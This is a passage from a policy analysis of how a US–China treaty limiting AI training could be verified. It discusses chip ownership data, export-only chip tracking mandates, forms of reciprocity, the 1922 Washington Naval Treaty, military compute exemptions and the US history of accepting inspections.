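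Satellites could supply part of the evidence without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that they can usually spot a data center with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A satellite could easily detect the site in Virginia, but it couldn't show whether the chips inside were training a model or answering customers' questions.

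### Agreements that limit only transfers

Domestic coverage matters less, and an export-only mandate fits well, if the parties promise only to keep chips from other countries. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to supply advanced AI chips to any country outside their agreement. An American company could then break the rule only by letting a chip go abroad, so checks at the border and on chips already overseas would catch most violations.

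Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly forbids the recognized nuclear powers to transfer their weapons to anyone, and a government can comply without opening its own arsenal to inspection. The draft AI treaty also has a transfer rule, under which parties would presumptively refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the coalition. If this were the draft's only rule, the United States would have to change little at home.

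Harack and colleagues think states could already verify some agreements to share AI chips. The recipient bears the burden of proof, much as it does under US export controls. It has to show that it isn't using the chips against the sender's interests, and the sender has to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

A transfer agreement would still have to cover some activity inside the United States. A foreign inspector would need some record of domestic sales to notice servers that smugglers buy there. Remote access is a bigger problem. If the parties also want to stop outsiders from renting chips, the agreement would have to cover the data center in Virginia, because its customers can be anywhere. Its operator would have to show who they are, though probably not everything they compute.

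### Who owns the chips and where they are

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most useful figures on both questions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

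Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To declare most American chips, the United States might therefore begin with these five companies' inventories. Smaller owners would take much longer to track down, but they matter under a treaty whose obligations start at 16 chips.

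American companies own chips in other countries as well as in the United States. If Microsoft puts a chip in Malaysia, the export mandate still applies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. The American share by ownership is almost the same as the share by location, but this is partly a coincidence, since the ownership figure covers only five companies and includes their chips abroad, while the location figure includes every owner's chips in the United States.

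It is also much easier to determine which country a chip is in than which building. Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of the chips to an owner, but the data centers it has located hold only 15% of them. It looked only for the largest data centers, so an official search should do better.

The user may be yet another party. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location doesn't show who is using it either. A treaty on training would therefore need records from both the owner and the developer.

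### How much an export-only mandate would cover

A rough calculation shows how far the Chip Security Act would fall short of a treaty's needs:

coverage = share of chips abroad × share of those under the mandate × share shipped after the mandate starts

If a quarter of chips are abroad, the mandate applies to 90% of those, and 40% of that group shipped after it began, then the mandate covers 9% of all chips (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.4). These inputs are illustrative. Epoch AI's figures, which measure compute rather than count chips, allow better estimates of the first two, but the third requires an assumption about growth.

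| Input | Illustration | One year after the start | Two years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share abroad | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Share of that under the mandate | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Share shipped after the start | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Coverage | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The first input is everything outside the United States. The second, the weakest of the three, assumes that the mandate reaches all the compute in third countries and none in China, which gives 18 ÷ 28, or 0.64. Some chips in China arrived legally, and future licensed sales there would need a security mechanism, so the true share could be higher. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. If the share were 0.9 instead of 0.64, coverage would be 15% after one year and 21% after two.

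The third input depends on how fast the industry grows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The table assumes that the total computing power of all AI chips ever sold grows at the same pace. One year after the mandate starts, 40% (1 ÷ 2.5) of that total would predate it, and after two years, 16% would. If the total only doubled each year, half would predate the mandate after the first year. The calculation ignores old chips that owners scrap, and old chips abroad that come under the mandate when someone resells them. Both would raise coverage somewhat.

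If the first checks start around December 2027, the 11% would apply in December 2028 and the 15% a year later. Fast growth solves the problem of old chips within a few years, but not the problem of chips in the United States. Unless more of the world's compute moves abroad, coverage cannot exceed 28%, or about 18% if China remains out of reach.

Even these figures overstate coverage for a treaty on training, because they count a chip as covered if Commerce can check that nobody has diverted it, regardless of what the chip is computing.

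A treaty that covered all chips on American and Chinese soil, old and new, would reach about 82% of the world's compute, minus any that either side hid. Covering the other 18% would require third countries to join. Equal rules would also mean monitoring far more chips in the United States than in China, because the United States hosts about seven times as much compute.

Scher and colleagues would object to judging a treaty by percentages, because they care whether there are enough unmonitored chips to train a dangerous model. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about an hour and a half.

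## What counts as reciprocity

American negotiators could reasonably call equal rules lopsided if most of the monitoring took place in the United States, and Chinese negotiators could just as reasonably reply that both countries had signed the same text. They would be using "reciprocal" in different senses. For rules on AI chips, the word can mean at least four things:

- the same rule: the text puts the same duty on every party
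- similar burdens: compliance costs each party about as much
- similar information: each party learns about as much as it reveals
- similar control: the parties share power over the checking mechanism, including who designs it, holds its keys and reads its data

The reciprocity gap, as defined earlier, compares rules. Closing it could still leave the other three unequal.

### How a rule can pass one test and fail another

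Two countries can have identical export laws and information can still flow only one way. Suppose a country that makes no AI chips copies the Chip Security Act word for word, so that both countries require a security mechanism on every AI chip they export. The United States can check the chips it has sold to the other country, but that country exports almost none and so learns nothing about data centers in Virginia.

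Burdens are harder to compare because the result depends on the unit used. If inspectors monitored every AI chip in the United States and China, the United States would have far more chips monitored, but both countries would have opened 100% of their chips. Neither the count nor the percentage includes the commercial secrets at risk or the value of a lead that one side gives up. Negotiators sometimes set unequal rules to even out burdens. Trade law, for example, exempts developing countries from some of the matching concessions that richer countries owe each other.

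Countries with equal rights to information can also end up knowing different amounts. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort alongside the coalition's shared technical body. Each effort would build on that country's existing intelligence services, so the country with better satellites or more informants would learn more.

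Control matters most when the evidence comes from the chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that anyone who extracted the private key a chip uses to sign its replies could fake the chip's location. China would have to trust that nobody had copied the keys of American-designed chips or built in a hardware backdoor to bypass the check. Baker and colleagues outline options for finding such backdoors at scale.

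Physical inspection gives the two sides more equal control than pings do, since a Chinese inspector who counts chips in person relies much less on American engineering. But inspectors have to enter the building, while a ping may reveal only a chip's general location. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a mechanism that both sides control equally and one that intrudes less. Compute accounting would need computers that both sides trust, which the *Mechanisms* report calls "a tall order".

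### Keohane's two conditions

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave an influential general account of reciprocity in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986). Peeler (2018), in *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order*, finds two conditions in Keohane's definition. The first is contingency, which means that what one state does depends on what the other has done, with good returned for good and bad for bad. The second is equivalence, which means that the things exchanged have roughly the same value.

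The four senses differ in what they require to be equivalent. Contingency is a separate requirement, and two countries could pass all four tests without meeting it. If the United States and China each limited AI training and published the same records for domestic reasons, their rules would match, but neither country's commitment would depend on the other's. If China then repealed its law, the American one would stay in force until Congress changed it.

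Contingency also makes verification necessary, because a state can't respond to a violation it hasn't detected. But detection alone isn't enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their comparison of AI treaty proposals covers detection but does not specify what response would deter a violator.

Keohane also distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. According to his abstract in the journal International Organization (1986), specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. For example, one country cuts its tariff on steel because another has cut its own, or each side in an arms agreement destroys a missile for every missile the other destroys. In diffuse reciprocity, equivalence is less strict, and a state may deal with a group rather than one partner. It may give more than it gets today because it expects the group's norms to bring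 it benefits later. Peeler's example of diffuse reciprocity is the World Trade Organization rule that a member that lowers a tariff for one member must normally lower it for all.

Under diffuse reciprocity, Britain might accept American tracking of its chips as part of a long security relationship, without asking for anything specific in return. China has no such relationship with the United States, so a treaty between them would probably need specific exchanges that each could check. Diffuse reciprocity is also easier to abuse, since the stronger state can always promise to reciprocate later.

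### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known test of unequal limits is the naval treaty that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in February 1922. Its central provisions limited capital ships, the class that included battleships. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) sets different totals for different countries but applies the same rules to their individual ships.

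| Party | Limit on replacement capital ships (tons) | Share of US limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No party could build a capital ship over 35,000 tons or arm one with guns above 16 inches. Every party also had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and how large the ship was. The treaty had no inspection clause, so each government relied on these reports and whatever else it could find out.

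Tadashi Nakatani's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online explains why Japan accepted the lower number. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's calculations were similar, which is why the American delegation insisted on 60%. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overruled his own officers because he wanted good relations with the United States and relief from the cost of a shipbuilding race.

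Kato also obtained Article XIX as compensation. It froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands held by the United States, Britain and Japan, though the United States could still fortify Hawaii. The freeze made it harder for the American fleet to operate near Japan, which partly offset the difference in tonnage.

The larger navies also had to give up ships. The treaty's scrapping tables list 13 unfinished American ships, compared with six unfinished Japanese ships and eight that Japan had planned but not started. Each country could convert two of the ships it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers. Britain gave up 20 older ships and four that it was building or planning. According to Nakatani, Britain accepted because it expected to come third if the race continued, while the treaty guaranteed it parity with the United States. The treaty also left the total tonnage of cruisers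 unlimited, and Britain needed cruisers to protect its long sea routes.

By the same-rule test, the treaty was reciprocal for individual ships but not for fleets. Its burdens were similar enough for all five governments to ratify it, though they disagreed about what the ratios meant. When France deposited its ratification, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

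By December 1934 Japan wanted to end the ratio system altogether, as its ambassador in Washington, Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. *Full Security*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, described the Japanese Foreign Office's alternative as an "agreed common upper limit", meaning the same ceiling for everyone. The US Secretary of State, Hull (1934), answered in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs should have "equality of security" rather than "equality of armament", that is, limits proportionate to need.

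Japan no longer considered the terms of the Washington Naval Treaty equivalent, although they had not changed since 1922. Each party's duties depended on the others staying in, because the exit clause ended the treaty for everyone once any party gave notice. Japan gave notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

For AI chips, the treaty is good evidence that a state will sometimes accept a lower limit if it gets something else it values. It is weaker evidence about verification, because a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard, while a small cluster of AI chips is easy to hide. Governments could hardly rely on similar self-reporting for chips.

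### When equal wording falls mostly on the United States

The *Mechanisms* report includes a short story that reverses the usual pattern. An American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that Americans will use the system to develop far more capable AI and threatens war if they continue. To avoid war, the two governments make a "mostly one-directional" agreement under which China verifies that American AI development is moving slowly.

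Scher and Thiergart offer the story as a plausible future rather than their main prediction. The crisis it sets in early 2026 did not happen, but the 80% premise is roughly accurate. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate China's share at about 11%, measured by power, and assumes it will reach about 15% by 2031.

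The story doesn't include the agreement's wording, but the text wouldn't have to single out the United States. A clause requiring each party to open all its AI chips to inspection would be enough. With shares of 75% and 15%, about 83% of the inspected compute would be American. With Epoch AI's shipment-based estimates of 72% and 10%, the figure would be 88%.

Such a clause would pass the same-rule test but put most of the burden on the controlling state, whereas an export-only mandate fails it and puts the burden on owners abroad. Americans therefore might not consider equal wording fair, and a senator could object to it for much the same reason that Malaysian companies might object to the Chip Security Act.

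Information could be more balanced than the burden. China would learn about many more chips, but if American inspectors could see all of China's smaller stock, each government would have a complete account of the other's. Control might even favor the United States, because its companies design the leading chips. If the agreement relied on functions inside those chips, China would be using American technology to monitor the United States, which would give it a reason to insist on inspectors.

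The United States would get peace in return, but little inspection. The story even suggests that China might receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. The deal would be contingent in Keohane's sense, since China would withdraw its threat only if it could verify the slowdown. But it is hard to call the exchange balanced when China's contribution is to refrain from starting a war.

### Is an export-only mandate unfair in itself?

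One defense of an export-only mandate is that an export license is a condition of sale. A Malaysian company has no right to an American chip, and it can decline to buy one if it dislikes pings and audits. A bank can likewise ask to see a borrower's accounts without showing the borrower its own. On this view, the United States owes the buyer a working chip but doesn't have to open its own data centers to inspection in return.

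Keohane's account partly supports this defense. Equivalence does not require each side to give the same kind of thing, so chips in return for checks could be a fair exchange. But the legal scholar Lewinsohn writes in *Paid on Both Sides* that in an ordinary quid pro quo, each party regards the other as obligated to do its part. The buyer and Nvidia have that relationship. The US government sets the conditions but promises the buyer very little, and it can tighten the rules for the next shipment or resale.

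It also matters who consents. The company agrees to the conditions when it buys the chip, but the Malaysian government may never have agreed to American checks on sales inside Malaysia. Peeler notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. This rule doesn't prohibit export regulations, because they are not a treaty, but it would let Malaysia decide whether to be bound by a treaty, a choice the mandate doesn't offer.

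Critics can also reply that buyers have little choice because so few companies make leading AI chips. A cloud company that refuses the terms may lose its customers to one that accepts. Keohane describes a similar imbalance between patrons and clients, where the patron may get better terms because it has more bargaining power. The client can resent such terms even if it agreed to them.

The strength of this reply depends on the buyer. A company that wants to train frontier models has few substitutes for American chips, while one with modest needs could rent compute or buy slower chips elsewhere. Even the Chip Security Act allowed for competition, since Commerce could waive the mandate partly on the ground that untracked foreign chips were plentiful.

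A condition can be fair even when the buyer depends on the seller. A ping that shows only that a chip is not in China places little burden on an honest owner and serves the purpose of the US export restrictions. A remote kill switch would be much harder to defend, because the buyer would have paid for equipment that a foreign government could disable. The claim that export-only mandates are unfair in themselves seems overstated for the checks now in the bill. It would be more convincing if Commerce later added intrusive checks and buyers still had no other supplier.

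The condition-of-sale argument, however, is an adequate reply only to a company that wants American chips, not to a Chinese government that the United States has asked to open its own data centers under a treaty, including those with Chinese-made chips. In treaty talks, the United States would be asking for restraint and access, and China could be expected to ask for the same.

A rule on exports does not have to be one-sided either. Article XV of the Washington treaty held warships that the parties built for outside countries to the same limits as the parties' own ships of the same type. The American equivalent would be to impose only those requirements on chips abroad that the United States also imposes on chips at home.

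### Four tests

The answers for the one-directional agreement assume that both parties open all their chips.

| Test | Question | Export-only mandate | Washington treaty | One-directional AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | Does the same duty bind every party at home? | No | For each ship, but not for fleets | Yes |
| Similar burdens | What does each party give up, in total and as a share? | Owners abroad carry most of it | Similar enough for all five to ratify | Far more for the United States in total, equal as a share |
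| Similar information | What does each party learn about the others? | Only the United States gains access | Same reports from all, no inspections | A full account of each other's chips |
| Similar control | Who designs the mechanism, holds its keys and reads its data? | Commerce chooses it and receives the results | Each party reports on itself | Depends on whether it uses inspectors or American chip features |

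## Military and classified computing

A treaty that put the same duty on every AI chip in the United States and China would cover chips used for intelligence analysis and war planning. Neither government would want its rival near those chips, and each would suspect the other of using them to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, including large ones that do no AI work. Their draft treaty therefore allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, though they admit that this difference could weaken the agreement if parties consider it unfair.

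Governments could agree on a national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state withhold sites or information from inspection, as the United States has done in some past treaties. An exclusion that applied to both countries would keep their obligations symmetric. But neither would know what the other's exempt chips were doing, and the country with more of them would have more room to cheat.

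An exemption for government sites might even cover the most advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, plans for a scenario in which the US government puts a single project under its control in charge of developing AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Experts disagree about how likely this is. If it happened, inspections of private data centers would matter much less, because the most advanced AI would be developed under the exemption.

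### What a check could reveal

An inspector, or a chip that reports on itself, could give a rival several kinds of useful information about a military site.

| Information | Where it would come from | Why a military might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Site registers, visits, pings | A rival could target the site |
| Capacity | Chip counts, power readings | It shows how much AI work the military can do, or how little |
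| Workload timing | Power meters, logs of when chips are on | A sudden rise in use might precede an operation |
| Network links | Cable inspections, network taps | They show which other sites depend on this one |

The draft treaty makes the location of data centers especially sensitive. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer, declared sites partly because such sites are easier to monitor and to strike in a crisis. The treaty also lets parties use military force, as a last resort, against hardware involved in a violation. A military that registered a classified data center would therefore be disclosing its location to a government that might one day claim the right to attack it.

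The draft also requires a party to show all its training code and data to the coalition's technical body before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. At a military site, the data might include satellite images or intercepted messages. The site would log inspectors' access, and they could not take storage devices away, but they could still remember what they read.

### Isolated networks and commercial clouds

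Many classified computers sit on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so the challenge that begins a ping can't reach their chips.

Connecting an air-gapped site to a network for location pings would remove the isolation that protects it, because the connection could also be used to steal secrets or attack the site. Staff could carry the messages in and out on a disk, but that would destroy the timing, which is the only evidence of where the chips are. A landmark server inside the site could time the replies, but the inspecting state would then have to guard a server in its rival's building, and sending someone to count the chips would be simpler.

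Military computing is also hard to separate from commercial computing. The US military rents computing from commercial cloud companies, so an exemption for military *sites* would leave some of its work open to inspection. An exemption for military *uses* would let a cloud company declare part of an ordinary data center off limits, and inspectors could not easily confirm that the customer there was the military.

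In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. They call technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widespread a "dead zone" for arms control, and find that states failed to reach agreements on almost all of them, including drones and cyber weapons.

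The same AI chip can serve a bank or an air force, and switching between them may take only a change of software. A limit on the size of training runs applies to both uses, so inspectors would not need to know whether a run was military. That makes violations easier to detect, but it does not protect other secrets on the same computers.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

Two states may fail to agree on arms control even when both would gain from it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is monitoring. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

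In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. (They get similar results when both can arm.) Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm in a given period. The monitored state will not cheat in secret if:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period, and k is its cost. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is what the cheat would gain from success compared with getting caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the largest expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit. The cheat can lose up to S if the attempt fails and the other state detects it, or if it succeeds, because in the model the other state notices new weapons at once. Better monitoring raises the penalty, so there is some minimum τ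 that deters cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement limits how close monitoring can be. As monitoring gets closer, the inspecting state learns more about how to attack or outbuild its rival. Beyond some point, no division of the deal's benefits can satisfy both sides, because either the inspecting state prefers to exploit its knowledge or the other state prefers to shut the inspectors out and arm.

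Acceptable monitoring therefore has to fall within a range:

minimum τ for transparency ≤ τ ≤ maximum τ for security

Suppose inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detecting cheating each month. If the host can safely allow inspections that give them up to a 70% chance, both sides could settle on 60%. If it can safely allow only 30%, no inspection agreement will work. The two states could still make a deal without inspections if satellites and spies already provided a 50% chance of detection.

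In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, the two states could always find a workable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. In theory, then, distrust alone doesn't prevent agreement. The difficulty arises because inspectors also learn other secrets.

Inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show how keeping security secrets in the same place as the evidence inspectors need can lead to misunderstanding. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. A military data center could cause the same misunderstanding, because a government might turn inspectors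 away either to hide a forbidden training run or to protect spy satellite images processed in the same building.

States can also have reason to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had become dangerously low and other countries didn't know it. A military with few AI chips might refuse a count for the same reason.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits their theory well, but much of it is what officials believed or said about the risks. Such judgments can be self-serving. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet political leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength.

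### What makes the range wider or narrower for AI

A large data center can finish a forbidden training run in days or even hours, so inspectors would have far less time to detect it than a rival navy had to notice a new battleship. This raises the minimum level of monitoring required and narrows the range of workable levels. If the fears behind the draft treaty are justified, successful cheating would also bring an enormous advantage, which raises the minimum further.

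Inspections also pose a security risk, because the same servers may analyze images and plan supply routes at different times. An inspector who could see everything they compute would learn about all of this work. The risk is probably greater for China, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a secretive state more than an open one.

A deal also gets harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state may be punished even though it complied. Coe and Vaynman make this point, though their basic model has no false alarms. An audit of chip time could easily produce false alarms at a military site, where the operator may refuse to explain some of the hours.

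Other features of AI computing widen the range of workable monitoring. Satellites can usually find large sites, so the inspected country gives away little by confirming where they are. Civilian companies own most AI chips, and inspections of their sites should expose fewer military secrets. A looser training limit would also need less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a small violation changes less.

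Most promisingly, a computer can check sensitive data on site and release only the result. If both sides trusted that computer, monitoring could become more accurate without revealing more information, but nobody has yet shown that rival militaries would trust one.

### What an exemption costs

Suppose a treaty exempts a military cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run uses 40% of that speed:

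10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

The Scher draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The cluster would reach that limit in about three days and could complete 126 runs of that size a year. It would reach 10²³ operations, the draft's limit for further training of existing models, in seven hours. Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% utilization, which would cut the time to reach 10²⁴ to 28 hours.

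Other proposals with a training limit set it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, and an exemption then costs much less.

| Training limit | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Number of chips that would need a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 79 |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 790 |
| 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 79,000 |

Exempting 10,000 chips would defeat the purpose of the treaty under the strictest limit. The exemption might still look harmless in a negotiation, because 10,000 chips are only about 0.05% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far.

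The calculation shows what the hardware could do, assuming the military has the staff and data for a large run. A single run at the draft's limit would use less compute than even DeepSeek's V3 did, so it would not produce a frontier model by current methods. The military could do more damage to the agreement by using its seven hours to improve a powerful existing model.

A fixed exemption would also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a military could do with 1,100 chips in 2028 what takes 10,000 today. The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods to prevent this, but inspectors would find such research hard to detect inside a military laboratory.

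### Four ways to treat a military site

| Treatment | What the rival learns | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Location, capacity, timing, and some code and data | Little at declared sites |
| Exclusion with a cap on chips | An upper limit on exempt computing | Anything the exempt chips compute |
| Managed access | One agreed fact | Everything else about the site |
| Verification of everything else | Nothing directly about military sites | What the remaining chips compute |

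Fully including military computing in the treaty would give inspectors the best evidence, but it is hard to imagine either the US or the Chinese military accepting it. Under the draft treaty's ordinary rules, an inspector representing China could block even a medium-sized training run by the US military. The draft's lighter checks for sensitive sites would avoid some of this, though Scher and colleagues leave the methods to the treaty's technical body.

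**Exclusion with a cap** would let each side keep a fixed amount of uninspected computing. The treaty would have to set the cap in H100-equivalents, so that a military couldn't stay under it by buying faster chips. It would also have to cap each side's total rather than each site's, because an operator might divide a training run among several sites. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory and record how many went to the military, without entering a military building. They would have more trouble counting chips that the military bought before tracking began.

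The right cap on exempt chips depends on the training limit. If each side's exempt chips must take a full year to reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations, each side could have only about 79, which no major military is likely to accept. With a limit of 10²⁶, each could have about 7,900, which seems more negotiable.

**Managed access** lets inspectors check one agreed fact without seeing other secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe an example from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. One factory made both banned and permitted types, so American negotiators proposed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the arrangement good enough.

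At a data center, the agreed fact might be that no training run had exceeded the limit since the last check. Inspectors could try to establish this through compute accounting. On the 10,000-chip cluster, a run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 10% of a month's computing, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the month's computing to rule out such a run. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the year's computing, and many of the jobs would be classified.

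Existing proposals for technical checks may not be precise enough. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in one month. They warn that small uses could be lost in the measurement error of power meters and similar sensors. Chip features and network taps might catch smaller uses, but they would also come closer to the classified information.

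Inspectors could more easily check whether the links between groups of chips are too slow for large-scale training. They could perhaps do this by examining the cables before the military loaded any secret data. However, slow links would suit a military only if it did its training elsewhere.

### Hardware guarantees at sensitive sites

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more ambitious form of managed access. Each AI chip would have a separate processor, housed in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could prove certain facts about what the chip had done. A military data center could remain air-gapped and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied with the rules.

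They give a similar example from biology. A laboratory that handles dangerous data might need powerful chips to analyze it. The added processors could let the laboratory prove that it was not training a powerful AI model on the data, without revealing what analysis it was doing. It would also need some way to show that the data had not been moved to another site.

Neither military would trust processors that only its rival had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design them together, or that each could supply one of a pair, with the device locking if the two processors disagreed. The paired design protects against a hidden flaw in either processor, but both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around them. That is harder, because engineers have much better methods for verifying software and chip logic than physical defenses.

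Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to withstand every attack by a state that has the device in its own building. Inspectors would therefore need to visit and examine randomly chosen devices. The devices might also log when they were on, and the host would have to explain any time they were off. At a military site, these precautions would reveal some of the location and timing information that the short statements were meant to protect.

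The host could also stop providing statements at any time. A rival would notice, but could only respond by other means, such as ending its own compliance. Devices that blocked forbidden work would be harder to evade, but a military might hesitate to depend on hardware that could stop operating in a war.

The proposal becomes more speculative when it moves from data centers to weapons. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a drone might carry a processor proving that it needs human approval for certain actions. They leave three problems open:

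- how to turn an arms control promise into a rule that a chip can check without revealing the rest of the drone's settings
- how to stop the owner from replacing the processor when a war begins
- how a rival could confirm the installation without learning too much about the drone

### Verifying everything else

The remaining option is to keep inspectors out of military sites. They would account for as many chips as possible elsewhere and subtract that number from the total that factories had made. If very few chips were unaccounted for, neither side could do much with them.

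Aarne and Petrie also argue that without close checks on civilian chips, a government could use them for forbidden military work. They expect a register to reach high coverage fairly easily because a few companies own most of the chips. But they concede that proving no secret government data center exists would be very hard, since a government could press companies to falsify their records.

If all 20.2 million leading chips were as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to account for 99.96% of them to leave no more than 7,900 unseen. Under the 10²⁴ limit, they could leave only 79 unseen. Old chips that owners had scrapped without a record would also count as missing, even though nobody could use them.

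This treatment also works only while militaries own few chips. If the US military openly holds 10,000 chips, at least that many will remain uninspected, however carefully inspectors check Amazon and Microsoft. The parties would have to add a cap on military chips or some form of managed access.

Intelligence agencies would try to monitor what remained. Scher and colleagues doubt that the agencies could always learn enough about military facilities, so their draft treaty also relies on whistleblowers. It protects public officials as well, forbids prosecution for good-faith reports and requires the parties to offer asylum. A soldier or intelligence officer could therefore report a secret training run to a foreign government and claim the treaty's protection. The US and Chinese governments would both find it hard to grant that right.

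## When the United States accepted or refused inspection at home

A symmetric AI treaty would fail if the United States refused to accept at home the inspections it wants abroad. Its record since the 1960s is mixed. International and Soviet inspectors have worked at American reactors, chemical weapons plants and missile bases, but almost always at sites the United States had agreed to list. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons.

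### Johnson's offer to open civilian nuclear sites

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. The 1967 draft required only those other members to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all their civilian nuclear work. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected. They feared that inspectors would disrupt work at their plants and learn their trade secrets while American competitors faced neither problem, according to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

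President Lyndon Johnson responded in a speech on December 2, 1967. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) quotes him as saying that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with helping to win over West Germany and Japan.

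The binding agreement that followed the speech, known as the voluntary offer, took effect 13 years later, on December 9, 1980. Under Article 1, the United States lists the eligible sites and can remove any of them. Under Article 2, the IAEA chooses which listed sites to inspect. Article 3 requires it to use the same procedures there as at similar sites in states without nuclear weapons. A listed American reactor could therefore be inspected the same way as a Japanese one, but Japan could not withdraw its reactor from inspection.

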